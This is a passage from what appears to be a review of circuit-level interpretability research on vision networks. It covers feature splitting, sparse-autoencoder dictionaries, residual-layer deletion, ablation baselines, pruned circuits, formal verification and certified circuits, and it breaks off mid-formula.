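They judged the groups with CLIP, a separate model that gives similar images similar lists of numbers. Grouping images by contributions gave more consistent sets than an earlier approach that grouped them by the activations of the whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the photograph, including things irrelevant to the channel, such as a boat or an aeroplane when the channel responds to vegetation on the horizon.

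The results also show roughly how common the problem is. Of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, only a few hundred became much more consistent when split, and Dreyer and colleagues consider most of the rest fairly monosemantic. This gives some support to treating channels as the parts of circuits, but it covers only the strongest activations. Cammarata had sorted images for a curve detector by hand and found that weaker activations can come from a more mixed set of images.

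CLIP is an imperfect way to decide what should count as one feature. One ResNet-50 channel appears to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in separate groups.

PURE also assumes that each pure feature has its own circuit, but the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is a counterexample. Splitting that circuit's final channels by their inputs could turn one sensible feature into two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such misleading differences in language models and calls them "phantom specialization". A split by inputs is more convincing if the channels that receive the output also respond differently to the two cases.

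### Channel circuits and feature circuits compared

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) directly compared circuits built from single units with circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features, using three vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. It measured faithfulness, the share of the class score that a circuit recovers on its own, where 0% is an empty circuit and 100% is the full model. The figures below are averages over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet images.

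| Parts of the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In CLIP, the selected units did little better than random ones, while the selected features recovered most of the score. In a blind comparison, people, including 16 with no expertise in the field, also found the features easier to interpret. The tests of whether the features were necessary were less informative, because removing random features lowered the models' scores by 78% to 90%, compared with more than 99% for the selected ones.

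The comparison somewhat favors features. A single feature can draw on every unit in the layer, and training has fitted the dictionary to the model's activations, so ten features can carry more information than ten units. The graph also includes nodes for what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, and one of these nodes appears in a circuit for detecting the left side of an object. The paper describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, so the gain from using features may well be smaller in a convolutional network.

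### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If features are the true parts of a network, two autoencoders trained on the same layer should find the same ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They matched the features from each pair of runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities, so that identical sets of features would score 1. TopK autoencoders, a common type that keeps a fixed number of features active, scored 0.54 on DINOv2.

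Fel and colleagues say that roughly half the concepts survive a new run and the rest are new. An average of 0.54 could also mean that every entry has a loosely similar partner in the other dictionary. Either would be a problem for circuits. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no match closer than 0.58 in another, so a rabbit circuit from the first run would contain a part missing from the second.

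Their remedy is to restrict where the entries can point. In an ordinary autoencoder, an entry can point in any direction, including one that no image produces. In an archetypal autoencoder, each entry must be a weighted average of real activations, such as 0.7 of one and 0.3 of another. Using every activation would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 typical ones. On DINOv2, a relaxed version that allows small departures from the averages scored 0.93 for stability and explained 89.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.5% for TopK.

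The restriction also helped in ResNet-50. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and tested whether a single entry could indicate that a given object was present. Accuracy rose from 81.5% with TopK to 96.0% with the relaxed version. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on how many kinds of object were in the set. The relaxed version's entries were also closer to the directions that the final layer uses to score classes, with a best average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for TopK.

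So learned dictionaries need not be unstable. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because restricting a method limits how much its results can vary. In Fel and colleagues' outline of the code, each entry starts as one of the typical activations, so runs that share those activations would also start from the same entries. Some of the stability might come from that choice, much as starting every gate at 1 improved Wang and colleagues' pathways. The collages and class directions are better evidence because they compare the dictionary with something outside it.

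### Removing layers from a ResNet

Even with the right features, a circuit diagram usually assumes that each layer builds on the one before. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this by deleting parts of trained networks. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet, removing almost any single block while leaving its skip connection in place had no noticeable effect, though removing one of the blocks that reduce the size of the grid did modest damage.

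The reason for the difference is visible in the equation for two blocks:

output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

In a residual network with two blocks, information can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. A VGG network has only one path, so deleting a layer breaks it.

Veit and colleagues also deleted several blocks at once and swapped pairs of blocks, and the error rose gradually in both cases. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the error was still around 20%, but removing 20 blocks caused a severe drop in performance. Deletion mainly destroys long paths. By their formula, removing 10 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks, but only 0.04% of those that pass through 27.

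In training, nearly all the gradient also came through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of the total. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks at each step, so that only short paths were available. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These experiments show that not all 54 blocks in a ResNet are indispensable, but they don't show that the blocks work independently. The term f₂(x + f₁(x)) depends on both blocks together, and because f₂ contains ReLUs, it doesn't generally split into one part for each path. For example, if f₂(z) = ReLU(z − 1.5) and both x and f₁(x) are 1, then f₂ gives 0.5 for their sum but 0 for each alone. Yan and colleagues measured joint contributions of this kind by switching blocks on and off. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since losing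 a block could remove a feature without changing the top class on most images.

### Refining a feature or building a new one

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offered one explanation for this resilience in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that a group of successive layers repeatedly improves its estimates of the same features, so many blocks don't compute new ones. Deleting one block would then make the estimates slightly worse, but later blocks could still use them.

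*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) expresses this mathematically. If h is the input to a block and F(h) is what the block adds, then for small F(h) the loss changes by approximately F(h) · ∂L/∂h. A block therefore reduces the loss when F(h) points against the gradient. On CIFAR-10, F(h) did so on average in every block of four ResNet designs, most clearly in the later blocks. Those later blocks mainly corrected predictions for images close to the boundary between two classes.

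But in two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the representation greatly, with additions up to twice the size of their input, and deleting the first block severely damaged performance. The other two designs, including the original 110-layer one, have extra convolutions on the skip route where the grid shrinks. In these, no single deletion had a drastic effect, and Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the extra convolutions take over much of the work of building new representations.

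Two layers in a ResNet may therefore belong to the same stage of a circuit. A circuit that builds curves from edges and then spirals from curves has three stages. But a rough estimate of "dog's ear" that improves over six blocks is better described as one feature, and a diagram with six separate ear detectors would exaggerate how many successive steps the network performs.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that in vision transformers, which also have skip connections, strongly connected features in neighbouring layers often point in nearly the same direction. A feature for Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 of one model and persists to the last layer. The circuit diagram shows it as a new node in each layer, although the skip connections carry much of it forward.

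### Features spread over branches

InceptionV1 has no skip connections, but its parallel branches raise a similar question about where a feature is. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), another article in the Distill project, Voss, Goh and colleagues found that some branches specialise, with curve detectors, for example, concentrated in the 5×5 branch of layer 3b. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) summarises their hypothesis that the two halves of a branch reinforce each other in training. Under this hypothesis, the first half comes to supply what the second half uses, and the second half then learns features related to the first.

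Gorton at first relied on this pattern and trained the autoencoder for 3b on the 5×5 branch alone. A later run on the whole layer showed that features were spread across branches more than Gorton had expected. The feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of its positive weight there, which is still a strong concentration for a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. Many other features in 3b were spread across branches, as were most features in a preliminary test of layer 5b.

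The features concentrated in the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors. The network's best-studied circuit therefore belongs to a family that is unusually easy to locate, so success with it is weak evidence that single channels will work as well elsewhere.

Bozoukov used TopK autoencoders with 32 active features to study layers 4a to 4e. Animal features tended to favour the 5×5 branches, and colour features in layer 4d favoured the 1×1 branch. One circuit runs from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b, through a more general animal feature in 4c, to features for white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. Bozoukov traced it by ablating the activations most closely related to one feature and looking for the largest effect in the next layer.

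This suggests that similar features recur in the same kind of branch from layer to layer, but the evidence is a set of chosen examples. Bozoukov counts the 5×5 branch as specialised because it supplies about 40% of the "norm" of the animal feature in 4c. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, so an even spread would give it 12.5% if the norm is a simple sum of weights, and 40% is well above that. If the norm is the usual length of a vector, an even spread would give about 35%, and 40% is only slightly higher.

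### What clustering the weights shows

Another way to look for parts is to group channels by how strongly they connect, regardless of what they respond to. Spectral clustering treats a network as a graph and tries to divide it so that most of the connection weight lies inside the groups. The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside it. A lower n-cut means the groups are more cleanly separated. For example, a group with a total weight of 100, of which 40 leads outside, adds 0.4 to the n-cut.

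*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer, because a few large weights can create apparent groups by chance. When each network was divided into four groups, every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. So did two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10. The paper describes even the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

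*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extended the work to a wider set of networks, including convolutional ones. Trained networks typically divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than their shuffled copies. Training therefore tends to organise the weights, but not into nearly separate modules. Circuits can still exist without such modules, because they can share channels and connect densely to the rest of the network. But the weights alone don't show where a circuit ends, which makes it harder to claim that it has natural boundaries.

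### When adjacent layers follow from the architecture

In VGG-16 and AlexNet, every connection joins one layer to the next, so any connected circuit must occupy consecutive layers. Finding that a circuit does so is not evidence of anything the network learned. The definition of a circuit can also force this result. Olah and colleagues' glossary allows connections only between adjacent layers, as does the transformer study, even though transformers have skip connections. Under that rule, a search can't find a circuit that jumps from layer 2 to layer 9.

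The architecture also limits where a run can start. The curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. By the standard receptive-field rule, a channel in InceptionV1's third convolutional layer covers 19 pixels, and over that distance such a curve departs from a straight line by less than one pixel. A channel in the 5×5 branch of 3b can cover up to 91 pixels, over which the curve departs from a straight line by about 21. Training could not have produced detectors for such wide curves in the third layer, so they come after line detectors partly because earlier receptive fields are too small.

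Other aspects of a circuit's position result from training. The wiring did not require a clean car detector to form in 4c, or the next layer to spread it over channels that detect dogs. Training also concentrated curve detectors in one branch of 3b, although the filter sizes probably made this more likely.

Researchers need to measure whether a circuit in a ResNet runs through adjacent blocks. Suppose a channel in block 10 receives an ear signal of 1.0, of which block 3 supplied 0.9 and block 9 added 0.1. A diagram that connects only neighbouring blocks would show the signal arriving from block 9, although block 3 computed most of it.

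## Whether a circuit carries the computation

A circuit can have sensible parts in plausible layers and still have no effect on the network's answer. Researchers check for an effect by intervening on the trained network to test whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary and specific. A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the results also depend on what replaces the ablated units.

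### Passing one test and failing another

A circuit with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that a wheel circuit and a bodywork circuit each output 1 on a photograph of a car, and the network computes the car score as ReLU(wheels + bodywork − 1). The score is 1 with both circuits and 0 if either is missing, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. A necessary circuit may also not be specific to one class. The bodywork circuit might also support the score for refrigerators, and removing it would then lower both scores.

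Removing units one at a time can also mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network with an input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units, v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x. The output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃, which equals x. When x is 1, removing v₁ changes the output from 1 to 0, and removing v₂ changes it to 2, so both seem necessary. But they cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output at 1. A researcher who tested only single units would keep all three, although v₃ alone produces the same output.

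### Four ways to replace a unit

An ablated unit still has to pass some value to the next layer. In an invented example, a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 3), where a is the activation of a wheel channel and b is the activation of a road-texture channel. On one photograph of a car, a is 4 and b is 2, so the output is 3. To test whether the wheel channel is sufficient, a researcher keeps a at 4 and replaces b.

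| Replacement for the road channel | Value of b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 2 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Its average over many images | 1 | 2 |
| Its activation on a photograph of a banana | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Its activation on the same photograph with the car painted out | 2 | 3 |

For the same network and photograph, the wheel channel can account for anywhere from a third of the output to all of it.

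Zero is a natural replacement value for a channel that is usually at zero when its feature is absent. If a channel is nearly always active, setting it to zero pushes later units outside their range during training. Using the channel's average avoids this but may give a value that no image produces. For example, a channel that is at 0 on half the images and at 4 on the rest averages 2.

Replacement activations taken from another image are individually realistic, but they reflect that image's contents. If the other image also shows a car, replacing the wheel channel's activation with its value there will hide the channel's importance. Replacement activations can also come from a copy of the original image, edited to remove the object but keep its surroundings. The road can then still support the answer "car" during a test of whether the wheels are sufficient, so passing this test shows only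 that the circuit is sufficient when the background is present.

Most studies of convolutional networks use zero, including the switching-off test that Wang and colleagues ran on their VGG-16 pathways.

### The connections behind a single channel

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez tested sufficiency for single channels in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. A kernel is a grid of weights that connects one channel to one channel in the next layer. The researchers chose a target channel, set some of the kernels leading to it to zero, and measured how well the remaining kernels preserved the target's response.

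They compared several ways of deciding which kernels to keep. Two of the scores are:

- SNIP: the average of |w × ∂f/∂w| over the weights w in the kernel
- ActGrad: the average of |a × ∂f/∂a| over the positions in the kernel's output

Here f is the target channel's response, and a is what the kernel adds at one position, before the filter sums all its kernels' contributions. A third score, FORCE, repeats the SNIP calculation in stages, because removing some kernels changes how much the others matter. The researchers add up each kernel's scores over a set of images and keep the kernels with the highest totals.

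Unlike a weight's size, its gradient depends on how the weight affects the target. A weight of 3 that multiplies a channel permanently at zero has no effect on the target, so its gradient and SNIP score are zero. Ranking weights by size would still put it near the top.

Hamblin and colleagues tried this on 60 randomly chosen channels in each of five networks: VGG-11, ResNet-18, an Inception network, an ordinary AlexNet, and an AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. Using 2,000 ImageNet images, they tested circuits that kept 13 different shares of the relevant kernels, from 99% down to 0.1%. They measured the absolute correlation between the target channel's original responses and its responses with only the circuit in place. The three gradient-based scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in some cases, and all three beat ranking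 by weight size.

They then used ActGrad to extract a circuit for each of the 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version trained with the penalty, circuits with half the kernels gave responses that correlated above 0.99 with the original response for every channel. Once circuits were cut to about a fifth of the kernels or fewer, the channels increasingly differed. Some quickly lost their original response, while a few kept it even with 0.1% of the kernels.

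A circuit of 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to one channel in AlexNet's third layer gave responses highly correlated with those of the intact channel. The circuit is small enough to draw in full, starting from the pixels. The thickest connections in the drawing seem to detect a magenta dot at the middle right of the channel's receptive field, but the feature visualisation of the intact channel suggests something far more complicated.

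Many channels do have small sufficient circuits, but correlation is a lenient measure. A circuit that outputs 1, 2 and 3 where the original outputs 10, 20 and 30 has a perfect correlation of 1, although the next layer would receive a tenth of the usual signal. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a circuit with perfectly inverted responses would also score 1. Hamblin and colleagues also chose the kernels and measured the correlation on the same 2,000 images. For their AlexNet category circuits, Andrade and Konkle used separate images for scoring, pruning and testing, including 30 new ones per category for the final test. Their circuits reached 91% of the unpruned accuracy, which is therefore better evidence that a circuit still works on unfamiliar photographs.

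### Separate circuits into one channel

Hamblin and colleagues also ran one of the better specificity tests in this research. A channel in the fifth layer of the penalised AlexNet responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the faces and cylinders share a hidden visual property, one circuit should produce both responses, but if the channel combines two unrelated features, each response should have its own circuit.

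The researchers pruned kernels once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. As they removed more, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the reverse. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers.

They then divided the same images at random into two mixed groups and pruned a circuit for each. These circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the responses to both groups equally well. Pruning to fit any small set of images might favour that set, but the random split shows that the separation came from the difference between terriers and cylinders. They found a second case in a channel that responds to monkeys' faces and written text.

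The same approach also divided a channel with a single meaning, a fourth-layer channel that detects concentric circles. The researchers tested it with drawn 90-degree arcs. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. Two circuits for different rotations shared fewer than a tenth of their kernels. Right-angled corners inhibited the original channel, and other small circuits preserved that inhibition. The channel therefore seems to combine separate detectors for parts of a circle with separate mechanisms for rejecting squares.

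These experiments concern what makes a channel respond. They leave open whether the channel matters to the network's final answer.

### Removing a concept from a network

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, looked for circuits that do affect the answer. Their method takes a few images of a concept and gives each pair of channels in successive layers a score:

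score(m, n) = average over images of |aₘ| × ∂‖Aₙ‖/∂aₘ

In this formula, aₘ is the activation of the earlier channel, and ‖Aₙ‖ is the overall size of the later channel's activation map. The score is high when the earlier channel is active and the later one is sensitive to it. The search then runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, choose the k channels with the highest total scores to the next layer.
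2. In each later layer, choose the k channels with the highest total scores from those already chosen.
3. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again in the light of the current circuit, until nothing changes.

Given 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, the search recovered every channel in a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. It also found other channels that respond to cars.

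For a controlled test, Rajaram and colleagues built an image dataset called CatFish. Each image has two small ImageNet photographs on a plain background, and its label names both, as in "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such pairs made from ten classes. Because they knew which concepts the network needed, they could remove the tabby circuit and check whether performance fell only on the tabby pairs.

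To remove a circuit, the researchers set the channels in the circuit's first layer to zero and recalculate the second layer. They then restore every second-layer channel outside the circuit to its original activation. This cuts only the connections between the circuit's channels and leaves the rest of the network running as usual, so it removes less than switching the channels off altogether.

Removing a concept's circuit greatly reduced accuracy on pairs containing that concept, while accuracy on the other pairs rose slightly. Without the sports-car circuit, the network was about equally likely to give a picture of a sports car and a loafer any label that included a loafer. This is good evidence that the circuit is necessary for recognizing sports cars and specific to them, because the network could no longer identify the car but still recognized the loafer.

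Removing randomly chosen channels had a negligible effect. This was a weak control, because the procedure cuts only the connections between the chosen channels, and two random channels seldom have an important one. Removing the most active channels was a stronger control, and it caused clear damage, though much less than removing the circuits.

Channels chosen for their large weights did no better than random ones, which shows that weight size alone is a poor way to find the connections that matter for a given concept. This doesn't refute the circuits Olah and colleagues read from the weights, because they also studied what each channel responds to.

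The CatFish network is an unusually favourable case, since it was fine-tuned to keep ten concepts apart. Rajaram and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on the original InceptionV1. They replaced the activations along the car circuit with those from a photograph of a banana. This changed the output for sports cars more than the same replacement did in circuits chosen by weight, by contribution to the output, or at random. So the car result doesn't depend on setting activations to zero, although the test covers only one concept.

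They also removed a circuit for reading text from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When a picture of a traffic light also contained text naming the wrong colour, CLIP had identified the light's colour correctly only 3% of the time. After the removal, it was correct 87% of the time. It must still have been able to recognise the lights, so the circuit was fairly specific to text.

### Circuits for everything in one photograph

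Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start with a single photograph and extract a separate circuit for each of the things it activates. For a picture of a scoreboard they found 17 circuits, including one for flags and one for the sky. Each circuit starts from a channel whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1% across all images, and grows forwards one layer at a time. A connection has to do well on two scores:

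- Neuron sensitivity is the fall in the later channel's activation when the researchers set the earlier one to zero, divided by the total fall across the next layer. If three channels fall by 6, 3 and 1, they score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
- Semantic flow is the share of the earlier channel's most activating images that are also among the later channel's most activating images. If four of ten are, the score is 0.4.

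The first score must be exceptionally high for its layer, and the second must be above average. The method counts increases in the later channel as zero, so these circuits leave out inhibition.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether circuits were necessary in four convolutional networks, using 100 random ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average output score after they set units to zero. They set the same number of units to zero for each of the last three rows.

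| Units set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

On average, removing the circuits lowered the score by 8.6, compared with 2.4 for random units and 1.6 for units outside the circuits. The difference between circuits and random units varied considerably across networks. Removing the circuits lowered the score seven times as much as removing random units in ResNet-50, but less than twice as much in MobileNetV3.

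Part of the difference is probably due to how active the units are. The circuits begin with exceptionally active channels, while a random selection includes many that are already close to zero, so setting them to zero changes little. Random units matched for activation would have been a fairer control, like the most active channels in the CatFish experiment.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that their circuits are faithful as well as complete. They define a faithful circuit as one that can do the task on its own, but their main experiment never runs a circuit on its own, so it tests whether the circuit is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. They come closest to testing sufficiency in an experiment limited to the last block of ResNet-50, where performance rises clearly as they add connections back in order of their sensitivity scores.

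The evidence for specificity is a single case. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations in a circuit associated with the dog. The two circuits had opposite effects on that score, as expected from their labels, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

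### Guarantees over a region of images

All these experiments use a finite number of images, so a circuit might match the network on every image tested but differ from it on one that is almost identical. Hadad and colleagues rule this out for small networks with verification software, which proves that a property holds for every input in a region.

They offer two kinds of guarantee. In the first, the replaced units have fixed values and the image varies:

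‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen image.

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, and δ is the largest difference allowed between their outputs. In the second, the image is fixed and the replaced units can take any values they reach on images in a given region. To check either one, the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then use the software to bound the difference between the two outputs.

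The search begins with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves a component out if the remaining circuit still satisfies the condition. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that checks the condition on sampled images with one that proves it for the whole region, using networks for four image datasets. The components were single units for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and whole filters for the other three, which included GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images used to guide aircraft on the ground).

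| Images | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold | Average size, proved | Search time, sampled | Search time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits held in every case and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On every set of images, more than half the sampled circuits failed. A single point of disagreement anywhere in the region counts as a failure, so a sampled circuit that fails may still agree with the network almost everywhere.

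The second guarantee allows a direct comparison of replacement values. Of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zero as the replacement, 46.4% held across the whole range of possible replacements, compared with 33.3% of those found with averages. For TaxiNet, averages did better, at 63.3% compared with 57.1% for zero. So neither is safer in general, and a circuit found with one fixed replacement often depends on that replacement.

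Hadad and colleagues also explain when a search that removes one component at a time can be trusted. In their three-unit example, it fails because adding a unit can break a working circuit. v₃ alone reproduces the output, but v₁ and v₃ together do not. They prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees at once. The proof assumes that the region used for replacements includes the region of images and that every mixture of activations from different images counts as a possible replacement. Under these conditions, the search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

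The guarantees are that a circuit is sufficient near particular images. A circuit proved sufficient for one photograph of a stop sign might fail on another taken from a different angle, and the full network might contain a second circuit that is also sufficient. *Certified Circuits* instead addresses whether a circuit changes when the set of example images changes.

Network size is the main limitation. The search needs a separate proof for nearly every component it considers, and each proof must cover every way units might switch on or off across the region. The CIFAR-10 searches took about 50 minutes on average for the first guarantee and 90 for the second. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verification software can now handle networks with millions of parameters, but AlexNet has 60 million, and VGG-16 would need a proof for each of thousands of channels. No one can yet give such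 a guarantee for the curve circuit in InceptionV1.

### Comparisons from transformers and language models

Vision transformers provide the clearest example of replacement by edited images. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues cut the object out of each photograph, had another program fill the gap with plausible background, and ran the transformer on both versions. They then removed connections one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with the one from the edited version, as long as the score for the class barely changed. The remaining connections made up the circuit.

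In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their own class almost perfectly. Random selections and circuits found by two faster methods from language-model research needed far more connections to do as well. But the test used only images of the target class, so a zebra circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would also have passed. The excluded connections also still carried information about the background, so a savannah may have helped identify the zebra.

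The removal tests are more convincing. Text added to a picture made CLIP give the wrong answer in about 39% of cases. Weakening the signals along circuits for the added words cut this to 2.8% for large text, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. For text around the border, accuracy on ordinary images fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

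Research on language models has raised a doubt about sufficiency scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many circuits of equal size by replacing some of the components in circuits that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, a common measure of faithfulness. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, in a task about comparing years, the correct answer. A misranking occurs when, of two circuits, the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

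In the task about years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits when signals were replaced with those from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit ranked higher had a share of correct answers that was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. Even with signals from other prompts, the score also misranked 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits found by four automated search methods, across four tasks.

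Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the remaining units. A circuit can score well because it happens to work on those unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. The dead units that become active during pruning in VGG-16 are an example of the same problem.

The 53.4% figure needs some care because the researchers counted correct answers while the circuits were running with signals from other prompts. Part of the gap between 4.4% and 53.4% may therefore reflect a difference between the two replacement methods, neither of which leaves the circuit in its normal surroundings. Zero was also not always the worst choice, and averages misranked more pairs than zero did in a task about identifying people's names. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about comparing convolutional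 circuits by their scores, particularly since many of those scores come from setting units or weights to zero.

### Which tests convolutional circuits have passed

The evidence differs by kind of feature, and the most thoroughly explained circuit has some of the weakest evidence about the network's output.

| Kind of feature | Sufficiency | Necessity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves in InceptionV1 | Passed for drawn curves, with hand-written weights | Not tested on class scores | Not tested on class scores |
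| Responses of single channels in AlexNet | Passed, judged by correlation | Not tested | Passed for a few channels that respond to two things |
| Objects in the late layers of InceptionV1 | Not tested | Passed for cars, and for the CatFish concepts after fine-tuning | Passed for the CatFish concepts |
| Things detected in one photograph, in four networks | Tested only in the last block of ResNet-50 | Passed, by a wide margin in the two ResNets | One example |
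| Output categories in AlexNet | Mostly passed, with 91% of the accuracy | Not tested | Not tested by removal |

Necessity has the broadest support, because removing a small set of channels damaged the answers of several ordinary networks. Sufficiency is better established for the response of a single channel than for the network's final answer. Specificity has convincing support mainly where researchers could predict which behaviours should survive, as with the CatFish pairs and the terrier channel. None of these studies tested the same circuit in an ordinary ImageNet network for all three properties.

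## Whether the same circuit is found again when images or settings change

A trained network's weights stay fixed while researchers study it. If a dragonfly circuit is part of the network, they should find roughly the same circuit after replacing a few of their dragonfly photographs, restarting the search with a different random seed or ranking the channels by another reasonable score. If they find a different circuit each time, their results depend more on their method than on the network.

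Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a method that always chose the first hundred channels would be stable but useless. Some instability is legitimate. Wang and colleagues found that photographs of a tench in an angler's hands follow different pathways from photographs of the fish alone, so the circuit should depend on which kind of photograph the search mostly uses. The fairest test is a small change that keeps the subject of the photographs the same.

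### Why a few images can change the result

Many searches score every channel on every image, average the scores and keep the channels with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this kind of search as statistical estimation. The researcher wants to know how important each part of the model is across all inputs of a certain kind, but can only estimate this from a sample. The resulting circuit depends on the sample and the selection rule as well as on the model. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

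Suppose a channel's score varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the search keeps channels with an average above 0.48. With 50 photographs, the measured average will typically differ from the true average by about 0.1. A channel with a true average of 0.8 will pass with almost any set of photographs, but one with a true average of 0.5 will pass with only about 58% of them. When a search ranks thousands of channels, many can be this close to the cut-off.

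### Deleting images at random

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify the borderline channels and leave them out. The method takes an existing search and runs it many times on random parts of the image set. With the default settings for ResNet-101, it has four steps:

1. Take 50 photographs of one class and delete each with a probability of 0.6, which leaves 20 on average.
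2. Run the search on the remaining photographs, keeping the same top share of channels in every layer.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions, and count how often the search selects each channel.
4. Mark a channel "in" if the search selects it more than 95% of the time and "out" if the search rejects it more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit consists of the channels marked "in" among the 3,840 output channels of the network's four main stages. Because 1,000 runs only estimate how often the search would select a channel, each decision must also pass a statistical test. The test keeps the chance of even one wrong decision in the whole circuit at or below 0.1%.

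Repeating the search takes little extra time because an image's scores don't depend on which other images remain. Anani and colleagues calculate the scores once, then repeat only the averaging and ranking. A certified search takes 2.4 seconds per class, compared with one second for a single ordinary search and about 17 minutes for 1,000 searches from scratch. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues, which cover changes to an image rather than to the image set, took far longer, even on much smaller networks.

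### How many changed images the guarantee covers

The number of changes covered, called the certified radius, is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

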